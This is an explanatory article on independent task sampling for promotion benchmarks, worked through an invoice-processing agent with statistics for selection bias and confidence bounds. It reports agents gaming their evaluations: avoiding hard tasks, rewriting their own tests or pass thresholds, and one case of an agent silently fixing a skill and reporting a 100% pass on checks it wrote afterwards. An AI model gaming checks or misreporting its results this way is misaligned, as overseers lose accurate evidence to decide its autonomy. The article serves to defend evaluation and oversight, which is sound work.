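# Independent sampling of evaluation tasks when an AI system can influence which tasks it is scored on

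## How a system comes to influence its own test

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that takes actions such as editing files, sending messages or queuing payments. An organisation that adopts one can supervise it closely at first and loosen that supervision as good results come in. Independent sampling of evaluation tasks means that someone other than the agent picks the tasks behind those results. This matters because agents often have some influence over which work reaches them, and so over what their test record contains. A record of mostly easy work can give a wrong overall picture even if every score in it is correct.

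Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort degrees of supervision by the user's role. An operator directs all the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the work, a consultant gives feedback and direction, and an approver steps in only when the agent hits a blocker or needs approval for a consequential action. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, since a very capable agent may still have to ask before every step. Somebody therefore has to decide when to move an agent from one level to the next.

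A *promotion* is a decision, based on test results, to give a system more autonomy or to replace the version in use with a modified one. The *promotion benchmark* is the set of tasks and pass rules that determine this decision.

### An agent with 1,000 invoices

A company might use an agent to process supplier invoices. The agent reads each invoice, extracts the amounts, matches them against the order and queues the payment. A clerk reviews everything it does. The company will drop the review if the agent gets at least 90% of invoices right.

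An *eligible task* is a task of the kind the agent would handle if promoted. A written rule must define which tasks qualify, and here it might be "any supplier invoice under €10,000, in any language or format". The *task population* is all the eligible tasks that the promotion decision covers, say 1,000 invoices. The *sampling frame* is the list or generator that supplies the test tasks, such as the log of the accounts mailbox. The frame may not match the population. For example, if paper invoices go to a different folder, a sample drawn from the mailbox log will never include them. The *population success rate* is the share of the population that the agent would complete correctly.

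Suppose 800 of the invoices are routine and the agent gets 97% of them right, while the other 200 are hard (bad scans, split deliveries, disputed amounts) and it gets 50% right. It then gets 876 right in total, a population success rate of 87.6%, and should fail. Now suppose the agent can avoid some of the hard invoices.

| Hard invoices avoided | Invoices in the record | Correct | Success rate in the record |
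|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 876 | 87.6% |
| 60 | 940 | 846 | 90.0% |
| 150 | 850 | 801 | 94.2% |
| 200 | 800 | 776 | 97.0% |

The agent can reach the bar by avoiding 60 invoices, 6% of the total. By avoiding 150, it clears the bar comfortably, and every score in the record is still correct. A manager who reads 94.2% will expect about 58 errors in the next 1,000 invoices, but there will be about 124 once the hard invoices are included again and no one reviews the work. This is a *false promotion*, because the system does not meet the standard on the task population.

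The general form is short. Write $s_i$ for the chance that the agent gets invoice $i$ right and $a_i$ for the chance that the invoice enters the record. Over many invoices, the rate in the record exceeds the population success rate by roughly

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(a,s)}{\bar a}$$

where $\bar a$ is the average of the $a_i$. With 150 hard invoices avoided, the covariance is 0.0564 and $\bar a$ is 0.85, which gives the 6.6 points between 87.6% and 94.2%. Had the agent skipped 150 invoices at random, the covariance would be zero and the expected rate would stay at 87.6%. So missing work does not distort the rate by its volume alone. The distortion comes from a link between what is missing and what the agent would have got wrong.

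Whether 94.2% is misleading also depends on how the company plans to use it. The figure fairly describes a narrower job if a clerk will still handle the avoided invoices after the promotion, but it is misleading if the promotion covers all 1,000 invoices.

Real invoice systems have gaps of this kind, usually for mundane reasons. *MADP* (Gosmar and Zenezini, 2026) describes a document-processing pipeline that received 955 documents in production and sent 29 of them to an older text-recognition system or a manual web portal because of unrecognised formats, badly degraded images or an operator's override. Gosmar and Zenezini left those 29 out of the accuracy evaluation and said so. An exclusion that small can shift a success rate by about three percentage points at most. The effect of human corrections matters more for promotion. On a test subset of 100 documents, the pipeline reached 98.5%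 with human corrections and 92.5% with automated checks only, and a company considering removing the humans would need the lower figure.

### Routes of influence

*Self-chosen evidence* means results on tasks that the system under test selected, wrote, filtered or could decline. A system can produce it in at least seven ways.

- It chooses its tasks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a framework for markets in which agents and people hand work to one another, warns that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. In the same framework a high reputation earns lighter oversight.
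- It writes the tests. An agent that misreads credit notes as invoices will probably write test cases with the same misreading built in, and pass them.
- It sets eligibility. If the agent also sorts the incoming mail, an invoice it labels "unrecognised format" leaves the population on paper before anyone starts counting.
- It declines tasks, or abandons them halfway, and the record keeps only the finished ones.
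- It decides which failures go into the log.
- It adapts to earlier results. Shown last month's failures, it can patch those exact cases, and a repeat of the same test will then overstate the gain.
- It shapes future work. An agent that steers awkward suppliers towards a telephone line changes which invoices arrive next month.

A system can influence its own test in several ways at once. *AEVAL* (2026), a paper on testing the "skills" that developers write for agents (reusable packages of instructions and code), describes a case from its own company's product. A newly updated skill failed on its first run because a configuration entry was missing. The agent quietly repaired the skill, ran it again and reported a 100% pass, against checks it had written itself after seeing the corrected output. An agent that is good at debugging will hide any defect it can fix in this way. *AEVAL* blames the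 result partly on having the same agent run and grade the skill, and partly on writing the checks after the output, so that they fit whatever the output happens to be.

None of this requires intent, because a habit of taking easy work affects the covariance above in the same way as a plan to look good. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 language models forced choices between tasks and made them carry out the ones they picked. The models had stable dispositions. For example, they picked shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing lists, than when it was creative. An invoice agent with that disposition would tend to leave the twelve-page statements for someone else, and if those are also the ones it gets wrong, its record improves. The experiments did not measure avoidance of difficulty itself, so they show that models have habits of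 task choice but not that models avoid tasks they would fail.

Sometimes a system leaves items out of its report because its instructions tell it to. *AutoDataBench* (2026) includes a prompt for a workflow agent, shown with an invoice-collection task, that tells the agent to list only the items it acted on and not to name the ones it skipped unless the job requires it. This is reasonable for a tidy summary, but a success rate computed from such summaries would leave the skipped items out of the denominator.

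### Memorised answers and cheating

Two better-known problems also inflate test scores. In contamination, test questions or answers have leaked into the system's training data, and it scores well by recalling them. In cheating, often called "reward hacking", the system games the scoring of a task it has been given instead of doing the work, for instance by marking a payment as matched without matching it.

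A clerk could distinguish cheating and memorisation from self-chosen evidence by re-grading all 850 invoices in the record by hand, then testing the agent on a fresh batch with the same mix of routine and hard invoices. If the agent cheated, its score drops on re-grading. If it memorised the answers, the grades hold but it scores lower on the fresh batch. If it chose its own evidence, the grades hold and it scores about the same on the fresh batch. The error then appears only when someone looks for the 150 invoices missing from the record.

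A system that writes its own tests can raise its score without explicitly cheating. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, point out that in ordinary reward hacking the system exploits a fixed checker. In their setting, the agent also rewrites the checker, so it can raise its score by switching to easier test cases or lowering the pass threshold.

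### Autonomy granted in steps

The problem can arise when human review is gradually removed. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific workflows in which agents may freely read files and edit inside the user's own directories but need approval for every workflow submission. Letting a class of actions run unattended would require evidence that the agent performs it reliably without human correction. *Soei* (2026) proposes five levels for coding agents, from suggesting code to merging and deploying it, and requires evidence before each move to a higher level. An agent earns a level for one class of task and loses it automatically if its results worsen.

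Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, give a full promotion rule. They divide an agent's consecutive outputs for one skill into windows and compute the share a human had to correct in each. To move up a tier, the agent's correction rate must be below a threshold and lower than it was three windows earlier. If a validated quality scorer exists, enough of the outputs must also pass it, and a human must authorise the change. Weber and Taneja concede that a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking, and they recommend planting occasional test items so that reviewers keep checking.

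Their formula also leaves out tasks the agent avoids, because it averages over outputs and an avoided task yields none. Suppose the invoice agent's early windows have the full mix, with one hard invoice in five, and its later windows have the mix left after it avoids 150 hard ones. If the clerk catches every error, the correction rate falls from 12.4% to 5.8%. The agent passes the improvement condition although its skill hasn't changed, and the human who signs the authorisation sees the same falling correction rate.

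A related mistake is to use good evidence to support a broader claim than it justifies. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes promotion depend on evidence that applies to the new state of the system. Proof that an agent analyses well does not show that it can act alone, and sandbox results carry over to live use only under explicitly stated conditions. For the invoice agent, this is a reason to fix the task population before looking at any scores.

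### Agents that keep the changes that score better

The other setting is self-modification. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) defines self-improvement as a process in which the system itself obtains and commits updates to the model's parameters or to the scaffold around it (prompts, memory, tools and control logic). *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao et al., 2026) divides the process into diagnosing a weakness, proposing a change, evaluating the proposal and implementing it if it passes. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent keeps submitting untested patches. It identifies the habit, drafts a new instruction to run tests first, tries the instruction on coding tasks set aside for this, and keeps it.

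The version in use is the *incumbent*, the modified version is the *candidate*, and whoever or whatever suggests the candidate is the *proposer*, which may be the same model. Promotion now depends on comparing the candidate's score with the incumbent's, and a candidate can win by passing on more of the hard invoices. Each row of the table can be read as a new version of the invoice agent, with the same skill as the last but a slightly greater tendency to pass on hard invoices. Even if nobody plans it, a loop that keeps whichever version scores higher will move down the table, raising the score from 87.6% to 97.0% over the four versions while the number of invoices processed correctly falls from 876 to 776.

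Guo and colleagues built a loop in which agents spent ten rounds rewriting both a game-playing program and its tests. Without outside checks, all 35 final programs had self-scores of at least 0.70, but 15 played worse than random. Pu and colleagues point out that in long-running loops, some agents also revise the procedure that proposes and accepts later changes, so an accepted bias can affect how the next candidates are judged.

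### The positions in dispute

People who build promotion benchmarks disagree about who should pick the tasks. Some let the system choose or write its own tests, arguing that it can produce many relevant ones with little effort. Others draw tasks at random from a population the system does not control. A third group adds deliberately hard tests, including edge cases, past failures, adversarial variants and changed environments.

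A random draw of tasks is better for estimating an agent's success rate, while a set of hard tasks is better for finding failures. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026), a study of how to pick a small set of tasks from ten public agent benchmarks, accordingly evaluates each selection method on both how well it estimates the agent's success rate over the full benchmark and how early it turns up failures. In the invoice example, a random draw of 50 should contain about ten hard invoices and about six failures, and its score will on average match the true 87.6%. Fifty hard invoices should turn up about 25 failures to learn from, but the resulting score of about 50% would be well below the agent's success rate on the company's usual mix of invoices.

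## The case for letting a system choose or write its own tests

Agents often test themselves because no one else can write tests fast enough. An agent that keeps rewriting its own code needs new tests with each edit. Even Guo and colleagues, who argue against relying on an agent's own tests, accept that a person cannot rewrite a full specification after every edit.

*Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) makes the builders' case at length. It discusses programs made of hand-written rules, which long took too much work to maintain because a new rule would fix one case and break another, and after enough patches people were afraid to delete anything. A coding agent can do that upkeep by reading the failures, editing the rules, adding tests to protect old abilities and rerunning everything. Weng had one write a program to play the Atari game Breakout. The program got stuck at 387 points because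 the ball had settled into a loop that never hit a new brick. The agent found the loop by inspecting the video and the last few dozen moves, then added an occasional nudge to break it, which raised the score to 507. Later fixes raised it to 864, the maximum. Weng thinks a human programmer might have kept tuning how accurately the paddle returned the ball, which was already good.

Open-ended work also has no ready test set. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Veritas* that most tasks collected from real use come without a verifier (a program that judges whether an attempt succeeded), so they cannot be used in a self-improvement loop until someone writes one. Tests written by people have faults too. When 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, they flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions.

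Zhang and colleagues built a system that writes verifiers without seeing any attempt or reference solution. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the official verdicts, its verifiers scored 0.79 on τ²-bench (customer-service dialogues) and 0.47 on Terminal-Bench (command-line work). The system was designed partly using those τ²-bench tasks, so the Terminal-Bench score is probably the better guide to how it would perform on unfamiliar work.

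Finally, a system may be able to identify its own weaknesses. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), an agent read the record of its own practice in a text simulation of a household and found that 1,366 of its 4,418 steps had produced no action because its reasoning hit the length limit first. Task scores alone would show the failed tasks but not this cause.

### The self-testing loop

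Guo and colleagues describe the state of a self-improving agent as a policy $\pi$ (the program that does the work) and a set of tests $T$.

1. The agent reads the failures, logs and scores from earlier rounds.
2. It writes an edited policy $\pi'$ and, if it sees fit, edited tests $T'$.
3. It runs the new tests on the new policy and gets a self-score, $V_{T'}(\pi')$.
4. If the score is good enough, it keeps $\pi'$ and $T'$. Otherwise it goes back to $\pi$ and $T$.
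5. It records what happened for the next round.

The trouble is in step 4, because the new score and the old one come from different tests. The difference between them has two parts:

$$V_{T'}(\pi') - V_T(\pi) = \underbrace{V_{T'}(\pi') - V_{T'}(\pi)}_{\text{change in the policy}} + \underbrace{V_{T'}(\pi) - V_T(\pi)}_{\text{change in the tests}}$$

Suppose the invoice agent starts with 20 test invoices, ten routine and ten hard. It gets 97% of routine invoices and 50% of hard ones right, so its expected score is 73.5%. It then rewrites the tests and ends up with 18 routine invoices and two hard ones. Its expected score is now 92.3%, although it processes invoices exactly as before.

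Running the old policy on the new tests removes this error, and Fan and colleagues' agent does so. It compared its edited and unchanged versions 13 times, using the same tasks and random seeds for both. But an agent that picks the tasks can still pick ones that suit the edit. Fan and colleagues therefore added a final confirmation on 256 practice tasks that the agent could not use while it worked on the edit. In one case the agent completed more tasks with an edit in its own small tests, but the reserved tasks did not confirm the gain, and the agent dropped the edit. Over four sessions it kept one edit, with which it completed 45.2% of held-out tasks, against 41.6% without it. A smaller model edited itself without running any tests, and its edit failed the confirmation.

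Fan and colleagues call the agent "its own examiner", but the deciding vote belongs to tasks it could not choose.

### Agents and evaluators that develop together

Some builders let the evaluator improve as well. Scores from a changing evaluator are not comparable, so *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) divides the search into epochs. During each epoch, one frozen evaluator grades every agent while the system develops rival evaluators and scores them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as human grades for olympiad proofs. At the end of the epoch, a rival takes over only if it outscores the frozen evaluator on that set. If one does, the system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator. If each evaluator's measured score is within $\eta$ of its true score on the set, a replacement can be at most $2\eta$ worse than its predecessor.

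Iacob and colleagues tested this on coding, on designing rewards for a simulated robot, and on writing papers and proofs. On DeepSWE, a set of software tasks, the resulting agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search with a fixed evaluator. The gains are harder to interpret where no objective test exists. The average acceptance rate for the agent's papers rose from 21.8% to 40.5%, but the panel was four AI reviewers, and the strictest accepted only 5%. On proofs, the agent averaged 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a system that people had engineered for the task. Excluding the search's own grader from the panel, the agent averaged 4.03 and the engineered system 4.08.

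One reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones, a bias that a writing agent could exploit. Iacob and colleagues countered this bias by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted.

The method in *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses no known answers. Within a single task, an actor does the work and an evaluator inspects the result with tools. In one budgeting task, the evaluator first checked only a workbook's labels and headers, while its revised version read the expense and revenue cells. A model with fixed instructions compares the old and new evaluators' reports on the same outputs. The new evaluator replaces the old one only if the model prefers its reports both when they are shown first and when they are shown second.

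On AutomationBench, a set of 600 office-workflow tasks, self-checking raised the success rate from 22.3% for a single attempt to 37.0%. A reference method that could see the real benchmark scores reached 42.6%. On 97 banking tasks, self-checking raised the rate from 35.1% to 49.5%, and the reference method reached 56.4%. Self-checking achieved roughly 70% of the gain from real scores on both benchmarks, though the reference method also searched differently. On 133 professional tasks from a third benchmark, GDPval, self-checking beat the strongest competing method that used no outside feedback by 2.3 points. The evaluator could change how it checked the work, but not the task's requirements or the rules for accepting a change.

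*VeriEvolve* (2026) builds evaluators from a task's instruction and starting state, then revises them using the states that agents produce.

### From live traces to repairs

An agent in live use can also draw tests from its own traffic. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (Ren and Ahn, 2026) describes a method for turning an agent's logs into a list of faults and proposed repairs. Ren and Ahn tried it on public conversation data and on 8,537 turns from 1,136 users of SharpInsight, a Chinese-language business-analysis agent that their team operates. Fixed rules search all the turns for failures, delays and repeated requests. A language model also answers narrow yes-or-no questions about 107 sampled sessions, such as whether a report contradicts itself. Each finding leads to a proposed repair and a metric for judging that repair. For example, 38.7% of normal-mode answers returned within five seconds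 failed, so Ren and Ahn propose that the agent retry empty or truncated answers.

A second loop checks the evaluators. To save money, the first pass had shown them only the start and end of long answers, typically about 6% of a long report. When they read 20 reports in full, the share they found free of contradictions fell from 90% to 5%. The method also does not count unknown outcomes as successes, because users who fail silently tend to leave. Of the 107 sessions, 46 had unknown outcomes.

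The repairs have not been deployed, and Ren and Ahn have tested their release checks only offline. The work is good evidence that traces can be used to locate faults, but not yet that the loop improves the agent. The agent also could not influence which sessions the evaluators judged.

### Adaptive testing

Computerised adaptive testing, common in medical licensing exams, also seems to support the builders. The test-taker's answers affect which questions come next, yet the result can still be a sound measure of ability.

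The method needs a bank of questions with known difficulties. Item response theory is the branch of statistics that models how ability and difficulty combine to produce right and wrong answers. In its simplest model, which has one parameter per question, a test-taker of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $b$ correctly with probability

$$P(\theta, b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

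*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) applies the model to language models and explains that the chance $P$ of a correct answer is exactly one half when ability equals difficulty. The answer is most informative at that point, because its information is proportional to $P(1-P)$. An algorithm picks the unused question with the most information at the current ability estimate, updates the estimate after the answer, and stops once the uncertainty is small enough.

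Take a bank with a question at every tenth of a point, and assume at the start that abilities follow a standard bell curve around 0. The most probable ability after each answer is then:

| Question | Difficulty | Answer | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | right | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.4 | wrong | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.1 | right | 0.36 |

Another system might answer a question of difficulty −2.0 correctly, miss one of difficulty −1.6, and then answer one of difficulty −1.9 correctly. It also gets two out of three, but its estimated ability is −0.41.

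The estimate is sound because the algorithm, not the test-taker, chooses the questions. The probability of a whole test is a product of terms $q_k \cdot p_k$, where $q_k$ is the chance that the algorithm selects question $k$ given the answers so far, and $p_k$ is the chance of the answer that came back. The algorithm uses only past answers and listed difficulties, so $q_k$ does not depend on the test-taker's true ability $\theta$ and cancels when comparing possible values of $\theta$. A test-taker can get easier questions by failing on purpose, but this lowers the estimate; a wrong answer to question 1 gives −0.40.

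The cancellation fails if the agent picks its own questions after looking at them. Two invoices may both have difficulty 0.4, one because it is a bad scan and the other because the amount is in dispute. An agent that reads scans well and handles disputes badly can choose the bad scan every time. It will then score higher than the formula predicts for its ability, and the difficulty correction won't adjust for this because the listed difficulties are the same.

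Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, ran an adaptive test on 38 language models. The test drew on a secure bank of 2,815 medical exam questions. Its statistical model accounted for each question's difficulty, estimated from the answers of over 40,000 students, and for how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers. The test needed 37 questions on average. Its ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full bank, while raw accuracy correlated at 0.912.

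| Model | Accuracy, full bank | Accuracy, adaptive test | Ability, full bank | Ability, adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.8% | 56.3% | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.1% | 62.5% | −0.18 | −0.24 |

The small model gets a higher raw score than the large one on the adaptive test because the algorithm gave it easier questions. The ability estimates rank the two models correctly. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses the same principle to match questions to a model's current level, including early in its training.

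Before promoting the agent, the company would still have to convert the agent's ability into a success rate on the company's actual invoices. To do this, it would estimate the difficulties of those invoices and average $P(\theta, b)$ over them. $P(\theta, b)$ must also fit the agent, and Zheng and colleagues warn that language models can succeed on complex questions while missing basic ones.

### Debugging and promotion

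Adaptive testing therefore supports letting a system influence its test, but not control the choice of tasks. Self-written tests are still useful for finding bugs. If the invoice agent writes 20 tests and three fail, someone can check those three, and any bug they expose is real no matter who wrote the test. But if all 20 pass after a patch, the company has learned little about invoices the agent didn't include.

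Generated tests can work well for debugging. In *Small but Mighty*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a search program to find small, strong test suites for agents that rewrite their own code. These suites rejected 59.9% of rewrites that changed the code's behaviour, with a false-alarm rate of 4.0%, while the repositories' existing tests rejected 25.3%.

Guo and colleagues give a formal limit on what self-produced evidence can decide. Let $\alpha$ be the chance of rejecting an edit that does no harm and $\beta$ the chance of accepting one that makes the agent worse. For any rule that uses only evidence visible to the agent,

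$$\alpha + \beta \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV}$$

where $\mathrm{TV}$, between 0 and 1, measures how different that evidence looks in the two cases. If the tests share the agent's blind spots, the evidence looks much the same either way. At $\mathrm{TV} = 0.2$, the two error rates add up to at least 0.8. The limit is mild when the agent's tests do separate good edits from bad ones, so it does not make them worthless. Guo and colleagues let the agent keep its tests for debugging and give a hidden outside comparison the power to block an edit.

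Many builders already accept this division. Iacob and colleagues replace evaluators only on the basis of known answers and keep a final test set out of the search entirely. Zhang and colleagues put their verifier-writing system through 32 rounds of proposed edits and kept the four that improved agreement with official labels on validation tasks. In *SEAR* (2026), a robotics system, the agent practises and can propose its own tasks, but a separate judge holds the test's starting positions and grading logic and ignores any success the agent claims. *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (2026) lets an agent rewrite its own guidance but returns a rewrite only if it strictly improves results on held-out tasks. EURISKO, Lenat's 1980s program that revised its own problem-solving rules, is an old precedent. According to the survey by Ren and colleagues, its success depended heavily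 on a user who interpreted the output and pruned unproductive rules.

Ren and Ahn require a new version to pass checks on every component before release. However, they validate the evaluators' judgments mainly by checking whether two models from the same developer agree, and those models could share a bias.

Lin and colleagues use no external acceptance test. However, their method resets after every task, so it chooses an output rather than promoting an agent, and they used the official checks to show that it works. Weng does not distinguish tests for debugging from tests for acceptance, and expects the loop to need less and less human involvement in systems with clear boundaries. That worked in Breakout, where the score is built into the game. An accounts department has no comparable score unless someone other than the agent checks a set of invoices.

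## The case for random draws from a task population the system does not control

When someone other than the agent checks a set of invoices, the statistical way to choose them is at random from a list the agent cannot edit. A random sample can be unrepresentative, but the checker can use probability theory to estimate how large the error is likely to be. If the agent chose the sample, the size of the error depends on invoices that nobody has looked at.

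### How a slight preference distorts a score

Take a population of $N$ tasks. Let $R = 1$ for a task that enters the record and 0 for one that doesn't, and let $G = 1$ for a task the agent would get right and 0 for one it would get wrong. Write $E$ for an average over the whole population. The success rate among the chosen tasks is $E(RG)/E(R)$, which is the share of tasks that are both chosen and right, divided by the share chosen. Subtracting the population success rate $E(G)$ gives the error:

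$$\frac{E(RG)}{E(R)} - E(G) = \frac{E(RG) - E(R)\,E(G)}{E(R)} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R,G)}{P(\text{chosen})}$$

The earlier formula for the invoice agent used probabilities and held approximately over many invoices. This version is exact for any record, regardless of how the record was produced.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, rewrote the same error as a product of three terms. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations. If $f$ is the fraction of tasks chosen, the standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, and dividing by $f$ leaves

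$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between a task being chosen and the system succeeding on it, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of success across the population, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for a success rate $p$.

Suppose there are 10,000 tasks, of which the agent would get 80% right, and 1,000 enter the record, with a correlation of 0.05 between entering the record and the agent getting the task right. Then $\sigma$ is 0.4, the middle term is $\sqrt{0.9/0.1} = 3$, and the error is $0.05 \times 3 \times 0.4 = 0.06$, so the record shows 86% instead of 80%. The agent only has to take on 10.75% of the tasks it would get right and 7% of those it would get wrong, a difference that a manager reading the log would have trouble noticing.

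Meng also converts the error into an effective sample size, meaning the number of randomly drawn tasks that would give an equally accurate estimate:

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2} = \frac{0.1}{0.9} \times 400 \approx 44$$

So the 1,000 chosen tasks are about as informative as 44 random ones. The invoice record from the first section is even less informative. The agent avoided 150 hard invoices out of 1,000, which produced a correlation of 0.48 and made its 850 recorded invoices about as informative as 24 random ones.

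Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help much. For 860 successes in 1,000 tasks, the usual 95% confidence interval is about 84% to 88%, which already excludes the true 80%. If 10,000 tasks are chosen from 100,000 with the same correlation, the error is still six points, but the interval is only a third as wide. Meng's own example is the 2016 US presidential election, for which a large survey suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and saying so to a pollster. At that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

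Meng points out that the sample can't be used to estimate $\rho$, which we would need in order to subtract the error. Every task in the record has $R = 1$, so the record contains no direct information about how chosen and unchosen tasks differ. A random draw makes the correlation zero on average and keeps it small in any one draw, typically about $1/\sqrt{N-1}$. For a population of 10,000 tasks that is 0.01, and the typical error from scoring 1,000 of them falls from six points to 1.2.

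Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, demonstrated the problem on PRISM, a dataset in which people rated language models' replies from 1 to 100. They had all the ratings, so they could compare each estimate with the true value. They made replies that users had rejected about twice as likely to be sampled as other replies, which amounted to a correlation of only 0.029 in absolute value when the sample covered 5% of the data. The bias persisted as the samples grew, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value well under 95% of the time. Companies that monitor live agents often collect data similarly, because a conversation tends to reach a human grader after a complaint or a flag.

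### Drawing the sample

The *inclusion probability* of a task is the known chance that it enters the test. In a simple random draw of 50 invoices from 1,000, each invoice has an inclusion probability of 5%.

1. Write the eligibility rule before looking at any results.
2. Freeze the frame. Someone other than the agent lists and numbers every eligible invoice, then stores a copy that neither the agent nor its developers can edit. They should also compare the list with an outside source, such as the bank's payment records, because a missing invoice has an inclusion probability of zero.
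3. Freeze the agent. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, require the evaluation set to be independent of the initial system, the development data and any randomness in the proposer. A developer who sees the drawn invoices first can tune the agent to them.
4. Commit to a random seed, the number that starts a random number generator. The same list and seed always give the same draw, so anyone can check it later.
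5. Draw the invoices.
6. Run and count every one. If the agent declines an invoice or abandons it halfway, the evaluator records a failure. The evaluator replaces an invoice only if it turns out not to meet the eligibility rule, and then takes the next one in the random order.

The commitment in step 4 stops people from choosing a favorable sample. If someone who knows how the agent does on each invoice tries 20 seeds and keeps the best sample of 50 invoices, an agent with a true success rate of 87.6% will score about 95% on average. One way to prevent this is to publish a fingerprint of the frozen list and take the seed from a public lottery held afterwards.

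### How many tasks a claim needs

A random sample of $n$ tasks with $k$ successes gives an estimate of $k/n$, but a promotion decision needs to know how low the true rate could plausibly be. The standard tool is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses the binomial distribution directly. For 95% confidence, the lower limit $L$ is the success rate at which an agent would have exactly a 5% chance of doing this well or better:

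$$P\big(\text{Binomial}(n, L) \ge k\big) = 0.05$$

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves that, at any sample size, this limit exceeds the true rate less than 5% of the time. The limit is slightly conservative because the number of successes is always a whole number.

*AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents after each change, turns the bound into a rule: the agent passes only if the lower limit reaches the required rate. This caps the chance of passing a substandard agent. The invoice company requires 90%, so the agent can fail on at most 12 of 200 randomly drawn invoices. Twelve failures give an observed rate of 94% and a lower limit of about 90.5%. The agent, whose true rate is 87.6%, would pass well under 1% of the time. The same calculation on the invoices it chose for itself, 801 right out of 850, gives a lower limit above 92%, because the bound accounts for bad luck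 in a random draw but not for selection.

With no failures, the equation simplifies to $L^n = 0.05$. To support a rate of 95%, the company needs 59 tasks, the smallest $n$ for which $0.95^n$ is at most 0.05 ($0.95^{58}$ is 0.051 and $0.95^{59}$ is 0.048). To support 99%, it needs 299. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) uses the formula to audit false alarms in a detector of AI-written text, where showing a false-alarm rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 clean documents. The table gives the number of random tasks needed at 95% confidence.

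| Failures in the sample | To support 90% success | To support 95% success | To support 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

These are minimum sizes, and good agents will often fail tests this small. An agent with a true success rate of 97% meets the 95% standard, but it has only a 17% chance of completing 59 tasks without a failure. Allowing two failures in 124 tasks raises its chance of passing to 28%. A company that wants to pass most agents of this quality needs a much larger sample.

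The company has to choose a required rate and a confidence level separately. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying control programs trained by trial and error, explains that the required rate expresses how much failure the user will tolerate, while the confidence level accounts for the uncertainty of a finite sample. More testing can't make up for setting the required rate too low.

The company must also fix the sample size in advance. If it keeps drawing until the record looks good, the formula no longer holds, and the company needs a method designed for repeated looks. It should also draw invoices one by one instead of in batches. If the sample consists of three suppliers' complete mail for a month, the invoices will tend to succeed or fail together, so 59 of them will contain less information than 59 separate draws. The bound covers one use of the sample, and reusing the sample to choose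 between successive versions raises further problems.

*READY or Not* (2026) applies the bound to agents that may send some cases to human review. It sets the cut-off for review on development data, freezes it, and then runs 375 held-out cases. The lower limit uses only the cases the agent handled alone, so it supports a claim about those cases, not all 375. This corresponds to the narrower promotion in the first section, where a clerk still handles the invoices the agent avoids.

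### Using the agent's confidence to steer the draw

A plain random draw spends most of its budget on routine invoices that the agent gets right. The agent may know which invoices are likely to go wrong, and an evaluator can use that knowledge without giving up control. The evaluator draws the doubtful invoices more often, records each invoice's inclusion probability $\pi_j$, and gives each result a weight of $1/\pi_j$. With $y_j = 1$ for a success and 0 for a failure, the estimate is

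$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j \in \text{sample}} \frac{y_j}{\pi_j}$$

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator weights each sampled item by the inverse of its chance of being drawn. An invoice with a 1-in-16 chance counts 16 times when it is drawn, so on average it counts once.

Suppose the agent labels 800 invoices "sure" and 200 "unsure" before the draw, and the unsure ones are exactly the hard ones. The evaluator draws 50 from each group.

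| Label | Invoices | Drawn | Inclusion probability | Weight | Correct in sample | Estimated correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 800 | 50 | 1/16 | 16 | 48 | 768 |
| Unsure | 200 | 50 | 1/4 | 4 | 25 | 100 |

The raw score is 73 out of 100, but the weighted estimate for all 1,000 invoices is 86.8%, close to the true 87.6%. The weighted estimate's typical error is 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for a plain random draw of 100 invoices. A plain draw would need about 180 invoices to get the error that low.

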